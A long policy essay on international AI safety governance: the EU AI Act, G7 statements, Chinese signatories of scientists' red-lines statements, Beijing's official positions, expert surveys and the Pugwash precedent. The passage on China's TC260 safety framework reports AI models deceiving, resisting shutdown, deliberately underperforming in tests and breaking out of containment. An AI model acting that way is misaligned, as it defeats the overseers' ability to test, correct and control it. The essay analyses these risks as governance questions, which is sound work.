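The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to what the scientists wanted. Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, such as those behind chatbots, have had to document how the models work and what went into their training. The law presumes a "systemic risk" from any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

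Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, fine a company and, as a last resort, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Britain has no such powers. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge how willing it is to use them against an American company.

Bengio, one of the best-known IDAIS signatories, had a small part in this. He chaired one of the groups of independent experts who drafted the EU's code of practice for the developers, although he did not speak for the Commission. The code covers loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the law.

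The EU's AI Act still falls short of what the Shanghai and London statements call for. Developers run most of the tests themselves and do not need official approval before a release. The Act bans some uses, including social scoring, which is also one of the ten examples the red lines organisers gave. It does not ban abilities such as self-replication, and it exempts military systems.

In summer 2026 the EU postponed another part of the Act. Tanner and colleagues explain that it deferred by 16 months the duties on "high-risk" systems, which concern the use of AI in sensitive decisions such as hiring. The postponement is good evidence that Europe was worried about the cost of regulation, but much weaker evidence that the EU had turned away from the scientists, because the duties on the most capable models were not delayed.

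The EU has also tried to pursue both growth and safety. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths for AI. In July a senior Commission official told the UN's dialogue in Geneva that the world needed an independent scientific baseline and should avoid a race to the bottom. Constantin notes that in September, shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping, the Commission called for global rules on AI.

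### Have liberal democracies moved from safety to growth?

Kraus argues that they have, and that the gap is therefore not only American. His main evidence is a series of texts from the G7, whose members are Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. The EU also takes part in the group.

The G7 was at first enthusiastic about AI. Its 2016 declaration supported AI research, and in 2017 ministers wrote of "immense benefits to our economies and societies". In 2018, in Charlevoix, Quebec, the G7 agreed a text that mentioned safety and misuse, but also the hope that AI would help solve pressing problems. The G7 became much more cautious after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 it started the Hiroshima AI Process and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers, which recommended tests for biological dangers and for models that replicate themselves. Leaders still discussed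 risks in 2024, and Pope Francis, whom they had invited to speak, called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

In June 2025 the G7 leaders met in Alberta and issued a statement on AI for prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". They expressed concern about AI's effect on power grids and about countries that might miss out on its benefits, but not about biological weapons or fraud. Tanner and colleagues found a similar gap in the leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June 2026, which left out the Hiroshima process even though officials had updated its reporting framework only a month earlier.

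This record doesn't show whether the gap is Western or only American. The G7 publishes what all its members will accept, and after January 2025 those members included the Trump administration. The 2025 statement might have looked much the same even if the other six had wanted to keep every word of the 2023 texts. The Canadian hosts may well have been content with it, given what Solomon was saying that month, but the statement alone doesn't show this, and it is even weaker evidence of what Britain or the EU wanted.

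Kraus cites several decisions that did not need American agreement, and these are better evidence. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act. Britain kept delaying its bill, and France turned against strict rules before Trump returned to office. Kraus attributes the shift to competition with other countries, lobbying and growing profits from AI, as well as to American pressure.

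He also lists counter-examples: British talks with China on AI, joint testing by several national institutes, and government support for scientific reports. In August 2025 he considered these "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". That judgement was reasonable at the time but no longer describes Europe well. He published it nine days after the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. Since then, the Commission has gained the power to enforce those duties, and Burnham has made human control the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency.

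At Évian, the leaders agreed on commitments to protect children, including safety-by-design and measures against AI-generated abuse images, and discussed how to share information about incidents. They also talked about regulation and infrastructure over lunch with the heads of the leading AI companies. The lunch can be read either as industry influence or as an attempt to deal with the people who build the most dangerous systems.

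"Safety" covers too many issues for the argument to hold as a single claim. European and British officials became less interested in regulating everyday uses of AI and in questions such as bias. They still supported testing the most capable models, and in 2026 they became more worried about losing control of them. The IDAIS scientists had concentrated on those models, so they lost less than the British human rights committee did when governments turned towards growth.

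### The three governments on the same demands

Scientists and their governments disagree about international cooperation mainly in the United States. Britain, Canada and the EU continued to support shared scientific work on AI risks, and none of them has rejected global governance outright. On regulation, the EU requires developers to test their most capable models, whereas Britain relies on developers to agree to testing. British scientists who want compulsory testing are therefore still at odds with their government, though it is far more willing than Washington to say that the danger is real.

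| Demand | Britain | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on developers | Promised legislation in 2025; no commitment to an AI bill in November 2026 | Proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025; minister favoured less emphasis on regulation | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Testing before release | AI Security Institute tests models if developers agree | Safety institute does research and cooperates with Britain's | Developers must test the most capable models; no official approval needed for release |
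| Red lines | Human control as a "core principle"; government opposed the superintelligence bill | Took part in the red lines campaign's workshops | Bans some uses, such as social scoring, but not abilities such as self-replication |
| International body | Seeks a G20 compact; has not proposed a body to verify it | Signed the Paris promise of a UN scientific panel and dialogue, neither of which verifies compliance | Signed the same promise; called for global rules in September 2026 |

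## The Chinese signatories and Beijing's position

Andrew Yao's signature does not commit Beijing to a position, just as Stuart Russell's does not commit Washington. But Yao and the other Chinese signatories are closer to their government than most of their Western colleagues are to theirs, and they seldom contradict it in public, so it is easy to mistake a Chinese professor's opinion for a message from the state.

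### The people and their posts

IDAIS lists 43 signatures on the first four statements from 25 people who work in mainland China. It lists none of them as a serving ministry official. Company executives are more common among them than among the Western signatories. The chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, both signed the red lines in Beijing.

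The table shows everyone who signed at least three of the four statements. It also includes two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy. Most of the details about their government links come from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment.

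| Signatory | Statements | Main post | Link to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | All four | Dean at Tsinghua and at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Xi Jinping praised his work in a public letter |
| Xue Lan | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Dean of Schwarzman College and head of an AI governance institute, both at Tsinghua | Outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Fu Ying | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Head of a centre for security and strategy at Tsinghua | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
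| Zhang Ya-Qin | Ditchley, Beijing, Shanghai | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| Zeng Yi | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of a national committee on AI governance |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | The academy has government backing |
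| Wei Kai and Hu Naying | Shanghai | Staff of CAICT | CAICT sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

Posts like these give people access to decision-makers. Singer and colleagues explain that policy ideas in China often reach the government mainly through academics, many of whom advise senior party leaders. Xue chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to always keep AI under human control. So when official Chinese language resembles an IDAIS statement, it may be because a signatory helped write both.

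Xue has no authority over policy. He can put a proposal to the State Council, which is free to ignore it. Fu's title is the easiest to misread because "vice minister" sounds like a current office, but she no longer holds it, and IDAIS lists her without any post. She presumably knows what her old ministry will tolerate, but that doesn't mean she speaks on its instructions.

The two CAICT employees come closest to being officials. Wei also chairs a working group of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the ministry guides. The alliance has collected voluntary safety commitments from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. He and Hu help to run the alliance, but in Shanghai they signed a demand for compulsory safety assurance. The ministry may be open to compulsory requirements, or it may simply let its researchers sign such statements as experts.

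None of the Chinese signatories had a mandate from Beijing to sign an IDAIS statement. Zeng did have one to serve on the government-nominated panel that advised on the first International AI Safety Report.

### The institute they built

Several of the signatories helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in at least some meetings. Launched in February 2025, it describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents.

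The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute gained support after Britain and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley. Several Chinese panelists welcomed it at a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI in June 2024. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating an AI safety supervision system but did not say which risks it would cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a Chinese research network of this kind, but months passed without an official announcement.

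CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, so the government didn't have to choose between them. Xue's governance institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch alongside the Paris summit, and Fu introduced the network to foreign readers in the South China Morning Post.

The document presented at the launch has much in common with the IDAIS statements. It calls for a scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and for countries to spend more on safety research. The English text also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The network's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

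According to Fu, CnAISDA was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues found this credible, but could not determine which part of the government had supported it or what the relationship was. CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in international discussions of AI, so someone who speaks for it abroad has something closer to a mandate than any IDAIS signatory does. Xue can speak either for CnAISDA or as an IDAIS signatory, and he needs a different introduction for each role.

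CnAISDA can advise the government and serve as a contact for foreign institutes. It has no known power to make a Chinese company test a model or delay a release. When Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas its British counterpart started with £50 million a year. Some of its members test AI models, but they did so before the network existed. In July 2026, CAICT launched an international initiative under its own name to pool methods for evaluating models, Tanner and colleagues report.

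American officials would find even basic cooperation awkward, because the Beijing Academy of AI is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it.

### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese officials have repeatedly voiced the scientists' main worry. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, collects many of their statements. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting and before the scientists had issued any joint statement, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that people must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

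China's top leaders have since issued warnings too. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. Its official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Five government ministries and commissions helped to organise the conference, and Xi's speech leaves little doubt that it had official backing.

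The most specific text came in September 2026 from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. In the third version of its safety framework, TC260 warned that AI was starting to improve itself and might develop faster than people could foresee or control. It listed disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models. It also covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly in tests, or breaking out of containment. The scientists had made a similar claim about deception in Shanghai 14 months earlier, but TC260 may have reached its view without their influence, because its framework cites evidence from the companies.

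China also supports an international body in principle. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it backed discussions within the UN on an institution to govern AI. Kratsios has rejected any such body on behalf of the United States. But a government can want a UN institution for reasons other than safety. In the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank help with building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. China has made such help a large part of its AI diplomacy.

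Official warnings about AI also do not all concern the same danger. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, called for a system for preventing AI security risks to be set up faster. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that he was worried hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security and its critical infrastructure. Because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, an English summary of his article could easily make his concerns sound like Yoshua Bengio's.

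### The Foreign Ministry's answer to Amodei

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents his statement as a response to company heads who wanted to slow down. In Xinhua's account, China appears to have rejected the slowdown and dismissed the fear behind it.

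The Chinese report supports a narrower interpretation. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026) includes the reporter's question, which combined the calls to slow down with Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "threat narratives", which could refer to the supposed threat from China as easily as to the threat from AI. He did not say how fast AI should develop.

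China had reasons to object to Amodei's essay whatever it thought about the pace of AI development. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story in Business Standard, treats Guo's reply as an answer to these proposed curbs.

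Chinese state media attacked the proposed slowdown, mainly as a trick. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily as saying that one aim was "to blunt China's AI advance". The newspaper still wanted the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who argue that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China. People who believe this will distrust even a sincere proposal, especially one that comes with export controls.

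A clearer refusal came on 2 December at a Hong Kong forum hosted by Tsinghua and two other universities, according to 谢 (2026), *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and the market to determine the pace. Neither man has the power to set policy, although the headline of Kanchwala (2026), *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, describes the speakers as leaders.

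Gao and Gong both opposed a slowdown but accepted some of what the IDAIS scientists want. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to the Beijing red line on self-improvement. Gong called for mandatory incident reporting. The IDAIS scientists never called for a general slowdown in their statements, so Chinese opposition to one is weak evidence against their red lines.

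### Few limits on Chinese developers

The lack of binding rules for China's own frontier developers is stronger evidence that Beijing does not share the scientists' priorities. China has no comprehensive AI law, though in May 2026 the government confirmed that it was speeding up work on one. In some respects China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. But the safety assessments it has required since 2023 focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content, according to Singer and colleagues, so a chatbot could pass one and still help someone make a pathogen.

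Beijing has prioritized economic growth since well before the slowdown debate. In 2023, Chinese regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI to give development and safety equal weight. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Xi and Premier Li Qiang met the company's founder and pushed for AI to spread faster through the economy.

Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence in China by how seriously top leaders discussed frontier safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and by whether concrete commitments followed. The result was mixed. Li talked about human control, but China's action plan set no limits on developers. A year later Xi used stronger language, but there were still no binding rules for developers.

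### How seriously does Beijing take catastrophic risk?

MIRI takes the optimistic view that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" on AI governance since at least 2017 and wants to coordinate on the dangers. It has an interest in this conclusion, because the international halt it campaigns for would be hopeless without China. Almost all of its evidence is statements rather than actions. MIRI also lists warnings by Yao, Xue and Zeng alongside those of Xi and his ministers, which makes the government look more alarmed than its own statements do.

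Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried, but that the government probably supports the network mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions, for which the network serves as a "passport". They do see signs that the leadership is listening, including the Politburo session. The sceptics also find support in Dong's article on Tsinghua's site, which found the international consensus more apparent than real, and in DigiChina's doubts about what Xi meant by loss of control.

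Beijing's wish for a say in international AI governance explained its position better in early 2025 than it does now. That wish accounts well for an English-language website and a launch in Paris, but less well for the TC260 framework, which addresses technical problems that Chinese companies and regulators will have to handle. Chinese leaders also have a selfish reason to worry about domestic AI systems, which could cause trouble inside the country even if foreign ones remain blocked.

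As of late 2026, Beijing probably takes loss of control seriously as a possibility. There is much less evidence that Beijing would make serious sacrifices to prevent it. The scientists' demands for compulsory testing and verified red lines would require such sacrifices, and for now the sceptics have the better case on those demands.

### Is a Chinese signature a sign of permission?

American signatories can publicly oppose Trump's AI policy, whereas Chinese signatories rarely contradict Beijing. One hypothesis is that a Chinese signature is therefore more informative, since it shows that Beijing permits the position, even if it hasn't adopted it.

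This is plausible because, as Singer and colleagues note, Chinese university presidents are generally party officials and research priorities stay in line with national goals. The months of silence before CnAISDA appeared also suggest that its founders needed approval.

When the signatories disagree with Western colleagues, they sometimes take a position that suits China. In her article on CnAISDA, Fu defended open-source AI, whose code or models anyone can download, against Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models this way could lead to catastrophe. She admitted that such models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find problems. Her position suits China because many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese. But Fu may well believe her argument, which also has Western supporters, so this is only weak support for the hypothesis.

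In late April 2026, Xue spoke at a meeting Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill about AI's existential risks (Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026)). He criticized regional and bilateral AI agreements as fragmented and less effective than they should be. His criticism is consistent with Beijing's preference for working through the UN.

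Zeng is the strongest counterexample to the hypothesis. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, which has never been Chinese policy. He has since kept his seat on the national governance committee and briefed the Security Council. However, the leading models at the time were American, so a pause would have done China little harm. Signing such a letter today would be a better test, because Chinese companies would also have to stop.

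Yao has also gone well beyond official language. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said of powerful AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The authorities support the conference, so his remark could equally be evidence that they permit such warnings.

That ambiguity is a general problem for the hypothesis. Any signature that goes unpunished can count as permitted, and nobody publishes a list of the Chinese scientists who declined to sign or whose institutions told them not to. Without such cases, an observer can't tell whether Beijing has approved a position or hasn't considered it.

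Permission to sign would also be weak evidence of policy, because Beijing permits opposing views, even among its advisers. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao put development first, while Xue, who moderated, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. Both men advise the government. Xue was free to sign a red lines statement, but that does not show whether the government will take his advice or Gao's when it writes its AI law.

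## What a joint statement shows when its signatories do not speak for governments

When scientists from two rival countries sign the same statement, readers often take it as news about the countries. The reasoning, which people seldom spell out, goes roughly like this:

1. Leading scientists from both countries signed the same text.
2. They are typical of experts in their field.
3. Governments share the experts' opinion, or the experts will bring them round to it.
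4. So the two countries have common ground.

Most accounts of a joint statement report the signing but don't explain what it shows. After the Venice meeting of 2024, Noema announced "the first-ever consensus among leading scientists from both East and West" on regulating AI as a global public good, although many of the same people had agreed on red lines in Beijing six months earlier. At Senator Bernie Sanders's meeting on Capitol Hill in April 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke alongside Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Xue's institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, reported "a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars" in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Of the four speakers, only Tegmark worked in the United States, and Sanders does not make policy for the Trump administration.

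Neither publication claimed that the two governments agreed, but a consensus of "East and West" or a meeting inside the US Congress can easily give that impression.

### What a signature proves

A signature shows that the signatory accepts the wording. How much this reveals depends on how the organisers chose the people and the topics. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advised organisers to invite people who would engage constructively, and suggested asking participants to set aside wider disagreements, such as those over US-China relations.

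This is sensible advice for anyone who wants a productive meeting. But people chosen for their willingness to cooperate, on a subject chosen because cooperation looks possible, will probably agree on something. Their agreement is weak evidence that the two countries could agree on anything harder. (The study came out on the same day as the Ditchley statement, so it describes how such meetings ought to work and doesn't assess IDAIS.)

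The same words can also mean different things to different governments. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) points out that China defines the risks of AI more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security than Western governments do. A Chinese and a Western scientist may sign a statement meaning exactly the same thing by "safety" while officials in their two governments interpret the word differently.

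### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus came out of the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore held in April 2025. Participants agreed on a list of research topics in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once people are using them. The word "consensus" can suggest wider agreement than that, and some press coverage presented the document as a bridge between the United States and China.

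A second exchange, in May 2026, added a fourth area: how society can prepare for failures and misuse that nobody prevents. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), describes itself as "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all in an individual capacity.

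Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on the steering committee. Treating the Singapore Consensus as independent confirmation of the IDAIS statements would therefore count some of the same people twice.

Some contributors do work for official bodies: the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes, the EU's AI Office, an Indian ministry, Singapore's media regulator and CAICT, the Chinese state research academy. Nobody lists a US government affiliation. The Americans came from universities, non-profits and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. So the exchange connected a Chinese state body with American companies and professors, but not with the US government.

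Agreement on research also requires few concessions. Casper and colleagues argue that countries can share much of their safety research with little or no competitive loss. That is a good reason to share it, but it also means that such an agreement is little help in predicting support for measures that demand more of countries or companies. A scientist who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and one who puts it at 50% can both want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, yet they may disagree completely about whether a company should have to pass those tests before it releases anything.

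The two countries have common ground on research. The better evidence for this is their own action plans of July 2025, in which both governments asked for work on interpretability. The Singapore Consensus adds detail, for example on how to remove dangerous knowledge from a freely downloadable model so that nobody can easily train it back in.

The contributors came closer to policy when they wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. The obvious way to provide these is a legal duty, which the White House would object to.

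### How typical the signatories are of AI researchers

Formally, the Western signatories speak only for themselves, but they might still be a fair sample of their profession. If so, a government that ignored them would be ignoring the experts in general.

The best-known evidence comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

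*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these answers with those of a Harvard audience, who answered nearly the same question before an event on the subject. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell between 40% and 60%. The Harvard question added a condition about "unimpeded" development and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had improved a good deal in the two years between the surveys. But a tenfold difference in the median suggests that people who attend events on AI risk are a poor guide to what researchers think. Participants in an AI safety dialogue know far more than the Harvard audience, but they also chose to attend.

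Researchers may have become more worried by late 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the median estimate of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the researchers put it at 1% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. This was probably the next round of the same series, and if so, the median had doubled in a year.

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton called a one-in-ten risk of extinction within the next ten years "not unreasonable". He was more pessimistic than the median researcher, even though his figure looks fairly ordinary beside these numbers, because the 2023 question had no deadline and included disempowerment.

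Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify much the same policy, because either is far too high. The reader is right about measures with small downsides. Someone who believes the risk is 2% has plenty of reason to fund safety research or require incident reports. The estimates matter more for measures such as a long halt in development, because the benefits people would lose have to be weighed against the risk.

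The 2023 survey fits this distinction, since its respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Opinion may have shifted since then. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey published in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

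That result would put signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence much closer to the mainstream of their field than in 2023. But "slowing or stopping" covers both a researcher who wants a six-month delay and one who wants a permanent ban. It is also not what the IDAIS signatories asked for. A researcher who wants to slow down may have no opinion about an international verification body, or may think it would never work.

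Many AI researchers, then, share the signatories' worry, though few feel it as intensely. It is much less clear whether the signatories' particular demands are as widely shared. The overall figures also combine researchers from many countries, so they can't show whether Chinese experts are as worried as Western ones, as the inference about two countries would require.

### The public and the UN's consultation

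The scientists' fear of AI is closer to American public opinion than the president's claim that an AI takeover is a hoax. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In that poll, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control.

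The poll is not a mandate, because "somewhat likely" has no number or date attached and people who fear a danger may not want the government to do anything in particular about it. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The blog's author is struck by how easily people hold both views. An elected government can reasonably reply that voters chose it knowing roughly what it thought of regulation, although extinction was not the main issue in 2024.

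The UN's consultation on AI governance appears to show the gap between governments and everyone else more directly. Before the Geneva dialogue of July 2026, the UN collected written submissions from governments, companies, universities, campaigners and individuals. UN's *FAQ* gives the total as 1,532. The respondents chose their priorities from seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and resources to use and govern AI;
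- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- making different countries' approaches to governance compatible;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

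The word "first" overstates how decisive this result was. The question asked respondents to pick up to four themes for urgent action without ranking them, as the OECD's submission (2026) shows. The ranking presumably reflects how many respondents in each group chose a theme. A foreign ministry could tick both capacity-building and safety, and many may have. The ITU gives no percentages, so safety could have been a very close second among governments.

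The result also concerns governments in general. Most of the UN's 193 members have no company that could build a frontier model, so missing out on AI is a more immediate problem for them than losing control of it. Their priorities are poor evidence of what Washington thinks, but slightly better evidence of what Beijing thinks, because China presents itself as the champion of these countries.

The consultation counts against assuming that governments rank the issues in the same order as experts. After the Geneva dialogue, the co-chairs listed four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divide between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of these is specifically about the extreme dangers that worry the IDAIS scientists. The UN describes the list as the co-chairs' own observations and says that the dialogue is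 not a negotiating forum, so even a meeting of diplomats with a mandate can produce a text that no government has agreed to.

### The case for signing anyway

Defenders of joint statements can accept that the signatories do not speak for governments, because the signatories never claimed to. If they had needed their governments' permission, they could have asked only for what those governments already wanted. The more serious question is whether a statement can do any good without a government mandate.

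Guest and colleagues describe two ways that expert dialogues and the statements they produce might influence governments. First, experts can work out the details of a proposal before officials need it, which could help lead to a treaty or a regulator. Second, a published statement could change what officials believe about the other country. American officials may avoid a safety measure because they assume China won't adopt it, while Chinese officials make the same assumption about the United States. If both learn from the statement that experts on the other side are worried too, restraint may look less foolish.

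The second mechanism depends on how much influence officials think the other side's experts have. An American official who knows that Xue advises the State Council may learn something from his signature, but a Chinese official who has read Trump's posts will learn very little about American policy from Russell's. Guest and colleagues addressed a version of this problem in 2023 by advising organisers to make sure participants understood the limits of one another's influence, because trust would otherwise suffer when a participant's institution acted against their views. Outside readers also need to understand those limits.

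Some evidence suggests that scientific documents shape what officials discuss. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 meeting whose participants thought that international forums were converging on a shared set of AI risks, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's first report. Governments had asked for both reports, so their influence doesn't show that a statement nobody requested has the same effect. The best candidate for such an effect from IDAIS is the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, two years after the Venice signatories asked for incident reporting. But hotlines are an old idea, and officials could easily have thought of one themselves.

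Xiao Qian (2026) makes a stronger claim for the scientists in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She argues that experts in IDAIS and similar dialogues are already discussing many of the technical issues in preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals, so the main obstacles are "less technical than political". Xiao is a deputy head of Xue's institute at Tsinghua, which gives her some reason to value the signatories' work.

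She is mostly right about the kind of cooperation she has in mind. The two governments could name categories of infrastructure that neither should attack with AI, or draw up a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. They have not done so because each suspects the other of being the attacker. She blames the United States for expanding sanctions and export controls, and China for not publicly setting out an agenda for the talks.

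Her argument doesn't extend to the red lines in the Shanghai statement. States can't verify a ban on self-replicating AI without a reliable way to check what a foreign company is training, and Bengio told the Security Council that researchers were still working on one. Even if two governments trusted each other a little more, they would still face this technical obstacle to the red lines.

Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and safety researchers have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a crisis. Expert opinion therefore does not necessarily become policy. The gap is also a good reason to hold the dialogues, since officials responding to an escaped AI system will need somebody who understands it. Yet she finds that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities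 to meet. At the Capitol Hill meeting, Xue proposed "safe zones" where they could work together on safety technology and monitor risks. Both governments would have to allow this, so even the kind of cooperation in the Singapore Consensus, which requires little sacrifice, needs some political support.

Another argument for signing is that governments change. A proposal that one administration rejects may be ready for the next, and a scientist who asked only for what Trump would accept in 2025 would have little to offer a successor who wanted more. But a new president can also undo what an earlier one accepted, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule.

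Statements can also do harm. Guest and colleagues warned that officials might see a dialogue as unauthorised foreign policy, or that outsiders might accuse participants of helping an adversary. They wanted organisers to avoid any association with one side of domestic politics. A meeting chaired by Sanders, one of the best-known left-wing politicians in the United States, was unlikely to reassure Republicans on that point, even if it was useful in other ways.

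In 2024, Chatham House was hopeful that exchanges between scientists could make AI safety less political, but it cautioned that politicians can co-opt, reframe or blame supposedly independent experts. The American vote against the UN's scientific panel has since shown that the caution was better founded than the hope.

### Pugwash and its limits as a precedent

The Pugwash conferences are the usual example of scientists influencing policy without speaking for governments. They grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. About thirty scientists attended the first meeting, in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957. Noema credits the conferences with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

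In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued more specifically that contacts with Western scientists, at Pugwash and elsewhere, helped to change Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence. On missile defence, the Western scientists argued that if one side builds a shield, the other will build more missiles to get through it. They had to overcome the natural belief that a defensive weapon can only make people safer. Soviet colleagues whom they convinced could take the argument to their leaders.

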